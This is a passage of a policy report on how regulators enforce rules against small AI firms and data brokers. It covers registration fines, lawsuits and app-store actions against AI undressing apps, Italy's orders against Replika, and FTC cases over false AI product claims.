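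Several firms registered long before the California Privacy Protection Agency fined them. Growbots, Background Alert and Cybba all registered after investigators contacted them. The agency says National Public Data did too, which makes the investigation a more likely cause of its registration than the dates alone suggested. A letter from the agency, backed by a penalty that grows every day, seems to be enough to get most American firms to register.

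The fine depends only on time, not on a firm's size or how many people are in its files. S&P Global, the financial data company, paid $62,600 for 313 days, as Orrick (2026) reported without naming the company. S&P can easily afford that, but it could be a serious cost for a firm with three employees. ROR Partners, a Nevada marketing firm, had used data on more than 262 million Americans and paid $56,600, according to National Law Review's *CPPA Fines Nevada Marketing Firm for Violation of California's Delete Act* (2025).

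Registration cases can also lead to cases over other violations. LocateSmarter, a broker in Iowa, required people to provide the last four digits of their Social Security numbers to opt out of the sale of their data. Of its payment, $36,600 was for the registration violation and $79,890 was for the opt-out violations, according to Orrick's *CalPrivacy fines data broker for alleged opt-out and registration violations* (2026).

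### When a firm denies being a broker

A firm can still dispute whether it had to register at all. Background Alert, a people-search website in California, compiled its reports from public records, which the state's privacy law largely does not cover. The agency responded, in CPPA's *In the Matter of Background Alert, Inc* (2025), that the company also guessed who a person's relatives, roommates and partners were. Those guesses are personal information even when the underlying records are public.

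Background Alert agreed to stop operating as a data broker for three years. It was the first business the agency had tried to shut down for not registering, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Shuts Broker for Registry Failure* (2025). If the company breaks any of the order's terms, it owes $50,000, and the agency can still go to court to enforce the closure. These terms are stricter than the agency's later description of the deal as a choice between closing and paying $50,000. Such a choice would make it cheap for a profitable firm to carry on. The order also binds the company's owners, so they would have trouble reopening the same business under another name.

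Datamasters, a Texas reseller, resembles a small AI deployer more than the other brokers do, because its products came from databases it licensed from suppliers. It offered lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions. It first told the agency that it did no business in California. Investigators then pointed to a spreadsheet on its website advertising records of 204,218 students in the state. The owner admitted selling nationwide lists without removing Californians, but the company withdrew that statement a few days later, after hiring a lawyer.

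The settlement in CPPA's *In the Matter of Rickenbacher Data LLC d/b/a Datamasters* (2025) left the dispute partly unresolved but changed what the firm could sell, even though the firm's main legal offence was missing a registration deadline. Datamasters had to delete any data on Californians that it had bought. If a supplier sends it more, it must delete the data within 24 hours and tell the supplier not to send any again.

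### Who is still missing

CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports that the register grew from 495 brokers in January 2025 to more than 580 in June 2026. By October it had more than 650. Most of the new entrants never faced a case, which suggests some deterrence, but some may be new businesses, and others may have registered because of the publicity around DROP. Cybba and SalesIntel both registered on time the year after they missed the deadline.

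Vermont, Texas and Oregon also require brokers to register, but their laws have less force. Vermont created the first register in 2018. As enacted, all three laws cap the penalty for not registering at $10,000 a year, which is less than California charges for two months. None of the three lets people ask all registered brokers to delete their data through a single request, as California's law does. In June 2024 the Texas attorney general wrote to more than 100 companies that appeared to have missed registration, a way to reach many firms at once with few resources.

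Comparing the four state registers gives a rough idea of how many firms are missing from each. In 2025 EFF and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, another campaign group, found that nearly 300 companies registered in at least one of the other states were missing from California's register, and more than 500 from Texas's. The states define brokers differently, so some of these companies may have had no duty to register. The comparison also can't count firms that registered nowhere.

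Registered firms don't always respect people's rights either. Before DROP existed, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, asked each of the 543 brokers then on the state's register what data it held about them. More than 40% never replied. DROP makes it easier to detect when a broker doesn't respond, because the broker has to log in and report a result for each request.

### Could a register of small AI deployers work?

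The hardest decision would be what triggers the duty to register. One person can build a product on a rented model in a day, so a rule for everyone who builds one would cover students and hobbyists and give officials far more entries than they could read. A threshold based on users or revenue would exempt them, but it would miss a product with few customers that harms many other people, such as a tool used to alter photographs of them. It seems better to choose a few risky uses, such as AI companions for children or tools that alter pictures of real people, and require every seller of those products to register.

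California's timetable would also be too slow. A broker that starts trading in January has almost 13 months to register, and an AI app could make its money and close in that time. A deployer would have to register before launch and update its entry whenever it changed models. That could burden a firm that switches models as often as FoloToy, particularly if each outdated entry cost $200 a day. A $9,500 fee would be more than many small products earn, but a free register would need public money.

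The firms that officials most want to find would be the least likely to register. All eleven brokers in the table are American, and most settled once the agency contacted them. An anonymous operator abroad would ignore both the register and any order. Its absence from the register would be useful only if intermediaries acted on it, for example by having app stores and payment processors refuse to serve any product in a covered category that lacked a registration number.

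Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion. A company that builds on a model already on file can use a simpler registration with a local office. It must show users the model's name and filing number, so an official can see from the product which supplier to call. In August 2023, Apple removed a number of chatbot apps from its Chinese store because they lacked the required permits.

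By the end of 2024, 302 services had filed and 105 products had used the simpler route, according to the Cyberspace Administration. Both totals have risen since, but 105 is very few for a country with so many app developers, so many small deployers had probably either launched without registering or been discouraged from launching. The Chinese assessment also checks answers against the state's political censorship rules. A country that only wanted to know who sells what could ask for a declaration without requiring prior approval.

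The EU AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027, so it is too early to judge how many firms will register. Most companion chatbots and image apps fall outside the high-risk category, and their makers will not have to register even then.

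## Applying the levers to AI undressing apps

Undressing apps, which use AI to make nude images of real people from ordinary photographs, are the small AI products that officials have pursued hardest. Since 2024, San Francisco has sued the operators of many undressing sites, Italy's privacy regulator has acted against one, app stores have removed hundreds of apps, and the United States and the EU have passed new laws. But *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy when the EU's ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

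Most of the victims are women and girls. A survey for UNICEF estimated that 1.2 million children had been targeted in 11 countries (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

### How the business is put together

A customer uploads a photograph of a person, the site passes it to an image model, and the model returns an image of the person without clothes. The first few images are often free and require only an email address, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). The operator then charges for more.

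The operator of an undressing app doesn't have to build the model. In *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), the San Francisco City Attorney blames free open-source models that people have trained further on pornography. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis examined in December 2026 sent photos to a model they labelled as one of Alibaba's open-weight models. If a site runs such a model itself, no supplier can cut it off the way OpenAI cut off the maker of the talking bear.

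Large companies provide most of the other services. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites and found that 62 apparently used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. Google's sign-in button worked on 53. Some sites took card payments through companies such as Coinbase and PayPal, either directly or through an intermediary.

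Smaller sites buy ads on social media. The largest rely more on referrals from adult websites and on returning customers, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. Other operators sell through Apple's and Google's app stores, which process the payments and keep a share.

The 85 sites together earned about $36 million a year, according to Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions*. That averages about $420,000 a site, although the biggest probably earn far more than the rest. A business of that size depends on many companies that could refuse to serve it, but it can replace most of them. A site that loses Google's sign-in button, for example, can ask users for an email address and a password.

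### Suing the operators

In August 2024, David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited undressing sites. He relied on state and federal laws against deepfake and child pornography, and on California's Unfair Competition Law. He asked the court to close the sites, ban the owners from opening similar ones, and impose civil penalties.

Some of the owners were anonymous until the city named them in an amended complaint in March 2025. By 2 June, ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two sites, had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction that also binds its owners. The payment was perhaps a few weeks' or months' income for two average sites, so the injunction probably matters more.

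Some domain registrars and registries, the companies that sell and administer web addresses, helped the city take sites down. A registrar can disable a site's address even when nobody knows who owns the site, but the owner can buy another address and start again.

Progress then slowed, and by February 2026 the total had risen only to 11 sites. Chiu told Mantzarlis that they had closed "at least in California". A site that blocks users in California can still sell to people elsewhere, who can use it on photographs of Californians. The city had served eight defendants and settled with two, Briver and a man named Richard Tang. It expected to win by default against at least three companies that had not defended the case, and it was still trying to serve one man eighteen months after filing.

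A default judgment against a foreign company may be as hard to collect as the European fines against Clearview. But two of the three companies, Defirex OÜ and CodeBionic Labs OÜ, carry the Estonian private-company suffix. If they are still registered in Estonia, a European authority could reach them more easily than San Francisco can.

Other plaintiffs have had less visible success. In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind the undressing service CrushAI. According to TechSpot, more than 8,000 ads for the service had appeared on Meta's platforms in two weeks.

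The lawsuit did not keep similar advertisers away. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 undressing tools on Meta's platforms between 10 September and early December 2025. Meta could have stopped these advertisements by checking them better, without having to prove anything in court.

The problem continued into 2026. On 9 September, Chiu wrote to Meta about 332 advertisements that appeared to contain AI-generated sexual images of children (*Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2026). Researchers had confirmed that 182 of them led to apps that could undress people or put them into sex videos. When the researchers reported 129 advertisements that were still running, Meta took at least a week to review the reports and replied that 73 of the advertisements broke none of its rules. Chiu gave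 Meta 28 days to explain how the advertisements had passed its checks.

Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against Clothoff, a well-known undressing site. In October 2025 it ordered the company behind the site to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The company is in the British Virgin Islands, so the authority faced the same difficulty as the regulators that pursued Clearview. According to Indicator, Clothoff's main address received 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Those figures are worldwide, so they don't measure the order's effect on visits from Italy, but the business as a whole was evidently growing.

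### How investigators counted the apps

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), the research arm of the American watchdog Campaign for Accountability, has counted undressing apps in the two main app stores three times. The download and revenue figures in the table cover all uses of the apps.

| Published | Apps that could undress people | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | 55 on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store | 705 million | $117 million |
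| 15 April 2026 | 20 on Google Play, 18 on Apple's store | 483 million | $122 million |
| 19 October 2026 | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

Apple's and Google's rules already prohibited undressing apps in January, as Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) pointed out. The companies removed some, but others appeared within months, according to Android Authority's *Apple and Google reportedly point users to ‘nudify’ apps despite banning them* (2026). Apple removed another 15 after the April count.

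For the April count, TTP searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and tested the results. According to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), the searches found 46 apps on Apple's store and 49 on Google's, of which about 40% could show women nude or scantily clad. The stores' advertisements and search suggestions sometimes led to these apps.

Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes the October investigation into what a child could find. The researchers used four test accounts for a fictitious 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. They ran 14 searches from each account, including ordinary phrases about photo and video editing, and tested the first 15 apps each search returned. They used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist, so the tests harmed nobody. All four accounts could download dozens of undressing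 apps, partly because the stores base age ratings on what developers tell them.

The rise from 38 apps in April to 135 in October doesn't show that the problem more than tripled, because the October researchers searched more widely. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, describes the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's revenue, but the apps earned that amount, and the stores receive only a share. She also counts Grok, the general-purpose chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, among the apps. If the total includes popular general-purpose apps, much of the money is unrelated to undressing anyone.

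### Why reappearance matters more than removal

The number of undressing apps in a store depends on how many arrive each month and how long each one stays. If ten arrive every month and each stays for six months, the store will have about 60 at any time. If it removes all 60 in one day but changes nothing else, it will have about 60 again six months later. If it finds and removes each new app within a week, it will usually have two or three.

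When a store announces that it has removed 15 undressing apps, officials learn little about how many people can still get one. They would learn more by running the same searches every month and recording how many working apps they find, how long each stays up, and whether the same developers return. Closing a developer's account should slow the release of new apps, at least until the developer opens another.

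San Francisco asked for something close to this in July 2026. Chiu wrote to Apple about eight apps and to Google about five, most of them presented as face-swapping tools. He demanded that the companies remove the apps, stop processing the developers' payments, and regularly review their stores to catch replacements. He accused the companies of aiding and abetting the sale of illegal images and gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply. According to TechSpot, the city could otherwise seek at least $25,000 for each violation.

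Apple and Google did not have to obey the cease-and-desist letters, although the headline of Tate (2026), *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, makes them sound like orders. Google still said it had removed all five apps. Apple removed three and told four other developers to fix violations or face removal, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. Apple's statement covered only seven of its eight apps.

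The companies acted on most of the named apps within about a day, far faster than any court in this report. But the October investigation found 135 undressing apps two months after the 28 days had run out, so any reviews the stores had introduced were not enough. San Francisco does not appear to have sued either store by early December 2026.

In October, three days after TTP asked it to comment on the new findings, Apple expressly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features. Sherman wrote on 3 December that the stores were still hosting such apps, and cited a Wired investigation of a network of more than 400 apps that could be used to make sexual deepfakes.

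Undressing apps are harder to detect by scanning than X-Mode's tracking code was. An undressing feature may run on the developer's server, appear only after the user pays, or start working after the store has approved the app. Apple calls this last tactic "bait-and-switch".

The feature may also be an unintended use of an ordinary tool. TechSpot reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps, and 70% let them put a face onto a nude image without any technical safeguard. None of the apps openly advertised this. A store therefore has to test what an app does, both before and after approval, and from a paid account.

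Removing an app from a store also may not stop existing customers from using it. When Apple and Google removed apps during the October investigation, the copies on TTP's test phones kept working. To protect victims from existing customers, a store would also have to stop the app's payments or disable installed copies, and an official could ask for both.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Take It Down Act, which the United States adopted in May 2025, deals mainly with the images rather than the tools that make them. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Section 3, which the FTC enforces, requires "covered platforms" to give people a way to request the removal of such images. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of.

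The Record describes covered platforms as services that host material from users or regularly publish intimate images without consent. These platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply. On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies with undressing tools, but it did not name the companies.

The letters accused the companies of having no process for removal requests and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*. The Act therefore lets the FTC seek a fine for a first breach, which it could not do against the location-data brokers. A missing request form is also easy to prove, as is a broker's missing registration.

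But a site could meet that requirement by adding a form and answering requests, while still making fake nude images of people. The duty to remove images also helps little if the site gives the picture only to the customer. The victim may not know which site made the picture, and the customer can send it to a whole school within minutes.

An operator could also argue that the Act does not cover it. In its letter to each site, the FTC said only that it had "reason to believe" the site was a covered platform. A site where customers upload photographs and share the results is probably covered, but one that only returns a file to one customer has a better argument that it isn't. No court appears to have decided the question.

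In September, the FTC was still inviting the public to report platforms in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a case against any of the 12 companies.

Minnesota went further and banned the tools themselves. Its legislature passed the law in May 2026 with only one vote against. xAI sued in late July, days before the law was due to take effect, arguing that it violated the right to free speech. On 4 September, a judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

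Grok had already changed in Minnesota (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*) before a federal appeals court put the state's law on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). Small operators may benefit from the pause without having paid for a lawyer.

### What the EU bans

The EU ban is part of the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. It concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Under European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties depend on what a company does:

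- A provider may not sell or offer a system that it intends for making such material.
- A provider of any other system breaks the ban if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A deployer may not use any AI system for the purpose of making such material. A deployer that gets such an image by accident has not broken the ban.

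The company behind an undressing site is normally a provider under the AI Act. The ban also covers general image generators, but they can stay on the market if their safeguards are good enough. According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result. The Act does not treat a private person as a deployer, so a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph at home would have to be pursued under criminal law or in a civil lawsuit.

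As with the Act's transparency rules, national authorities enforce the ban against most small firms. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new positions for its AI work. A week before the ban began to apply, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

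The AI Act sets a lower cap on fines for small companies. If a company's only product were an average undressing site, with revenue of about $420,000, it could be fined at most 7% of that, or about $30,000. That is less than a third of what Briver paid in San Francisco, so authorities will have to rely more on their power to take systems off the market. EU market surveillance rules also let them, as a last resort, require internet companies to restrict access to a website, which may be the only measure that works against an offshore operator.

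### Proving a breach of the EU ban

Many sites now ask customers to tick a box confirming that they have the consent of the person in the picture. This is unlikely to satisfy the law, because the customer's tick does not show that the person consented. Under the amendment's recitals, which explain its purpose, a system intended for making nude images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that person's consent.

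Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not quite prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable real people. In theory, a site could have recognised that the picture was artificial and allowed it for that reason.

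An official could close this gap by using photographs of adult volunteers who have agreed to the test. If the site generates a nude image of a volunteer without asking that person for proof of consent, the official has evidence that it would do the same with anyone's photograph. Mantzarlis proposes a similar system with donated images and legal protection for testers. The official could instead demand the operator's records of how it handles uploads, but an anonymous operator is unlikely to provide them.

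On the first day, the Commission also sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it asked what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading through their services. These larger companies have European offices and money to lose, so the requests may produce results sooner than a case against an offshore site.

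Pressure on large platforms will still miss a lot. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 50, 46 of them women, who were depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. For 22 MEPs, they found a "gateway" page, which shows the politician's name with a biography or portrait and links to an undressing tool.

Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm happens on small and often offshore sites, while the Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on the largest platforms. They want the ban to cover gateway pages, and they want app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve. Some registrars helped San Francisco voluntarily, and this requirement would make such help mandatory. It would also burden many innocent customers, so requiring these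 companies to act on a regulator's list of known sites might be a better start than requiring them to investigate every client.

### Did the traffic fall or move?

If closing one site only sends its customers to another, the number of victims may not change. Counting closed sites can't detect this, but measuring total traffic might. The available figures, however, come from different groups of sites.

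| Period | Sites | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | The 16 that San Francisco later sued | 200 million visits, or about 33 million a month |
| Six months to mid-2025 | 85 sites | 18.5 million visitors, probably a month |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | More than 10 million visits |
| October 2026 | The ten most-visited sites | More than 38 million visits |

Thred gives the 18.5 million figure as a six-month total. It is more plausibly a monthly average, because ten leading sites alone received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, and Indicator describes that as only 4% more than six months earlier.

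The first two rows suggest that traffic fell after San Francisco sued. In early 2025, 85 sites seem to have attracted fewer people a month than 16 sites had a year before. Part of the difference may come from the switch from counting visits to counting visitors, since one visitor can make several visits. But ten of the most popular sites closed or blocked users in California during the ten months after the lawsuit, so a real fall is plausible.

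Any fall in traffic did not last. The ten most-visited sites in October 2026 had more traffic than the 16 sued sites had in early 2024. Traffic to the top ten appears to have grown almost fourfold since October 2025, but the list may have included different sites each year, and some may also sell other kinds of AI pornography. Clothoff's growth in 2025 could have come from customers of the closed sites moving to surviving ones or from growing demand. No one has published data that would distinguish between these explanations.

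These figures also leave out customers who move between websites and apps. A site that loses its web address can send customers to an app, and an app removed from an app store can send them to a website. An official who tracks only websites or only apps could mistake this movement for successful enforcement.

The EU ban is a better test, because it applies in some countries and not in others. In October 2026 the EU accounted for 6.3 million of the 38 million visits, or about 17%. If the ban works, that share should fall during 2027. Customers who use a virtual private network would make the fall look larger than it is, so researchers would also need to track how many new victims come forward in the EU.

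## Applying the levers to chatbots and AI services

Officials who pursue undressing apps want to shut them down, but most chatbots and AI services are lawful products that many people like, so the aim is usually to make the firm fix a fault and keep operating. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did this within weeks with Replika, a companion chatbot.

### Replika's first two months

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017. Users create a virtual friend, therapist, mentor or romantic partner and talk to it by text or voice. In March 2023 the company claimed 2 million users, including 250,000 who paid (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back*). At $69.99 a year each, subscriptions would have brought in about $17.5 million a year. Luka told the Garante that it had designed its own AI models, so it may not strictly be a small AI deployer.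 However, the Italian case did not depend on who had made the model.

The Garante acted after journalists published tests of Replika. It found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people even when they said they were children. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service allowed children from 13 if a parent agreed.

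The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy as soon as it received the order. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so this amounted to a ban. The authority's president issued the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases that requires the full board to confirm the decision within 30 days. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done, and disobeying the order would have been a crime.

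| Date | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2023 | The Garante issues its urgent order | 0 |
| 3 March 2023 | Luka reports that it has blocked Replika in Italy | 29 |
| 31 March 2023 | Luka reports an age check, a new privacy policy and limits on sexual conversations | 57 |
| 22 June 2023 | The Garante suspends the ban, on six conditions | 140 |
| 27 February 2024 | The Garante opens proceedings for a penalty | 390 |
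| 10 April 2025 | The Garante decides on a €5 million fine | 798 |

The two dates in March are those of Luka's letters, so the changes came earlier. The age check required a date of birth and blocked anyone under 18. Someone who failed it had to wait 24 hours before trying another date, a delay the Garante calls a cooling-off period.

Luka also removed erotic roleplay in early February, but its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Tong that this had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with investors. The timing makes that hard to accept entirely, although Luka made the change far beyond Italy. Some users were distraught, and one man in Denver, who considered himself married to his chatbot, called it "a shell of her former self". In late March the company restored the feature for some users, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some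 users* (2023). Luka told the Garante that only people who were already active on 1 February could have sexual conversations. An official who orders a change to a companion chatbot should expect some adults to experience it as a loss, and could require the firm to warn users first.

### Why Luka responded when Clearview did not

Luka, like Clearview, is an American company that has not shown that it has an EU office. But it offered its app to people in Italy, so the Garante did not have to prove monitoring. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) cites Luka's report that it had complied by cutting off its Italian users as evidence that it had users in Italy.

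Unlike Clearview, Luka also had Italian customers to lose. It asked the Garante to lift the ban on 31 March and again on 26 April, then attended a hearing in May. Compliance was also easy, because a developer can quickly add a date-of-birth check and a company can block one country's users without changing the rest of its service. Clearview had no easy way to pick out Italian faces.

Reputation and the app stores may have mattered as well. Tong reported that many leading venture capital funds avoid businesses associated with pornography, and a consumer app needs the public's trust more than a police contractor does. Apple or Google could have removed Replika from its store, but neither is known to have threatened this, so it is unclear from this case how much the app stores mattered.

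Luka's later behaviour suggests that access to the Italian market mattered more to it than a possible fine. When the Garante opened penalty proceedings in February 2024, eight months after suspending the ban, the company sent no defence and did not ask for a hearing.

Urgent orders can also work on a larger company. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training.

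### The fine and the remaining gaps

The Garante announced the €5 million fine in *AI* on 19 May 2025, more than two years after the changes it had wanted most. The fine was about a third of Luka's estimated 2023 subscription income. Under the EU AI Act's lower cap for small firms, a fine of 3% of that income would have been only about $525,000.

The Garante had also tested the new age check and found it easy to defeat:

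- A child could register with a false date of birth, then enter the real one in the profile and keep the account.
- The 24-hour wait did not work in a browser's private mode, where someone who had failed the check could try again with another email address.
- The chatbot asked users to confirm their age only if they stated outright that they were under 18, and ignored less direct clues.

Luka had 30 days to fix these faults and 60 days to report back. In July 2023 it had told the Garante that it met all six conditions for ending the ban, including the age check and the waiting period. It had also said that its mobile app checked ages even before the ban, but the Garante found no such check. If the Garante had had its staff test the service soon after it reopened, they might have caught the gaps much earlier than 2025.

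Luka's appeal against the decision was still pending in May 2026. The company may benefit from a ruling of 18 March 2026 that annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI. The Court of Rome decided that case on jurisdiction alone and did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026). OpenAI had opened an Irish company before the fine, which would normally make the Irish authority the lead regulator. Luka claimed in 2023 to have staff in the Netherlands who made decisions about data, but it never gave the Garante the name or address of a Dutch company. If Luka can prove the claim on appeal, it could argue that the Dutch authority should have led the case.

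The Garante opened a separate investigation in 2025 into the data Luka used to train its model. It does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026.

### False claims about what an AI product can do

American consumer law works fastest against firms that exaggerate what their products can do. The FTC has long treated a factual claim as deceptive if the company lacked a reasonable basis for it when making it. The agency can ask for the test results, and if there are none, it can show that the claim is deceptive without inspecting the model.

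DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a "robot lawyer" and promoted it as comparable to a human professional. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a lawyer's. In September 2024, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The final order is dated January 2025.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent tests found it was only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. The agency announced a settlement in April 2025 and made it final that August. Workado paid nothing but had to stop making accuracy claims it could not support.

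State consumer law can do the same. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, referring to how often the software made serious fabrications. The Texas attorney general investigated and found that the figure was probably inaccurate. In September 2024 the company agreed to explain how it measures accuracy and to warn hospitals about the software's limits. It paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing.

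In some cases the AI is almost incidental. The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025 over promises about earnings and refunds that the company allegedly made to small businesses buying its automated sales agent. The agency says some buyers lost as much as $250,000. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that three of the five cases in the FTC's 2024 sweep of AI companies were familiar frauds of this kind. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms that had falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service based on "active listening". The three paid $930,000 in total.

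These settlements became final about four months after the FTC announced them, but the investigations had started earlier, as in the location-data cases. Settlements like these suit lawful products because the firm can keep selling once it describes the product honestly. But they do little to improve the product, since Workado could have kept selling the same detector without the 98% accuracy claim.

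The FTC may soon broaden what it counts as a false claim. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which an AI developer probably deceives customers if it steers a model's answers towards aims they don't expect and doesn't clearly disclose this. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that this would punish constitutionally protected editorial choices. Its example is Truthly, a chatbot that openly promotes a Catholic view but also advertises that it tells the truth, so its disclosure might not protect it. The risk would be greater for a small firm with a distinctive product than for a large firm that can afford lawyers to word its disclosures.

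### Rytr and the lawfulness of a general tool

Rytr's case concerned what customers might do with its product, whereas the DoNotPay and Workado cases concerned the companies' own claims. Rytr sells an AI writing service, and one option produced testimonials and reviews from a few words of input. Some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*.

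In September 2024 the FTC, then under a Democratic majority, accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the means to deceive people. The majority reasoned that the "likely only use" of the review option in Rytr's writing tool was to produce fake reviews. The December 2024 order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews, but did not ban the rest of the tool. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

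A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identifies three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

- It supplies the deceptive marketing material itself, much as X-Mode wrote misleading privacy notices for app developers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
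- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The new majority found that none of these applied. The original complaint did not identify any published fake review or allege that Rytr knew of one. A real customer could also use the option honestly, by asking for a first draft and editing it. On the unfairness charge, the majority found that the complaint did not adequately allege injury and that there was no evidence that any harm outweighed the benefits. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

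Politics influenced when the FTC set aside its Rytr order. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review old orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr order as the first the agency set aside as a result.

The new majority has the better argument about evidence. The FTC's first complaint against Kochava also failed because it alleged only possible misuse. Investigators might have avoided this problem by comparing text in Rytr's records with reviews on shopping sites. The pencil comparison is less convincing because Rytr, unlike a pencil maker, could see what its customers produced, and its records showed some accounts producing far more reviews than an honest customer could need.

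Under the current FTC, an official would probably have to prove that the firm knew about the misuse. The official could do so by sending the firm examples of published fake reviews and the accounts that produced them. If the firm kept serving those accounts, it could hardly deny knowing. The EU's ban on undressing apps does not require proof of knowledge, since a lack of safeguards can be enough to break it.

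### New laws for companion chatbots

Several American states no longer rely only on general consumer law. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, cites California's SB 243, a New York statute and Connecticut's SB 5. New York's rules took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line.

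New York also requires the chatbot to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that it isn't human. California requires a notice if a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Under California's law, an operator that knows a user is a minor must also give reminders every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Both laws apply to the company that offers the companion, including a small firm that rents the model.

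The states enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. California lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a case can start without a regulator. As with Illinois's biometric law, total damages could exceed what a small firm owns. According to Alston & Bird, the White House issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself.

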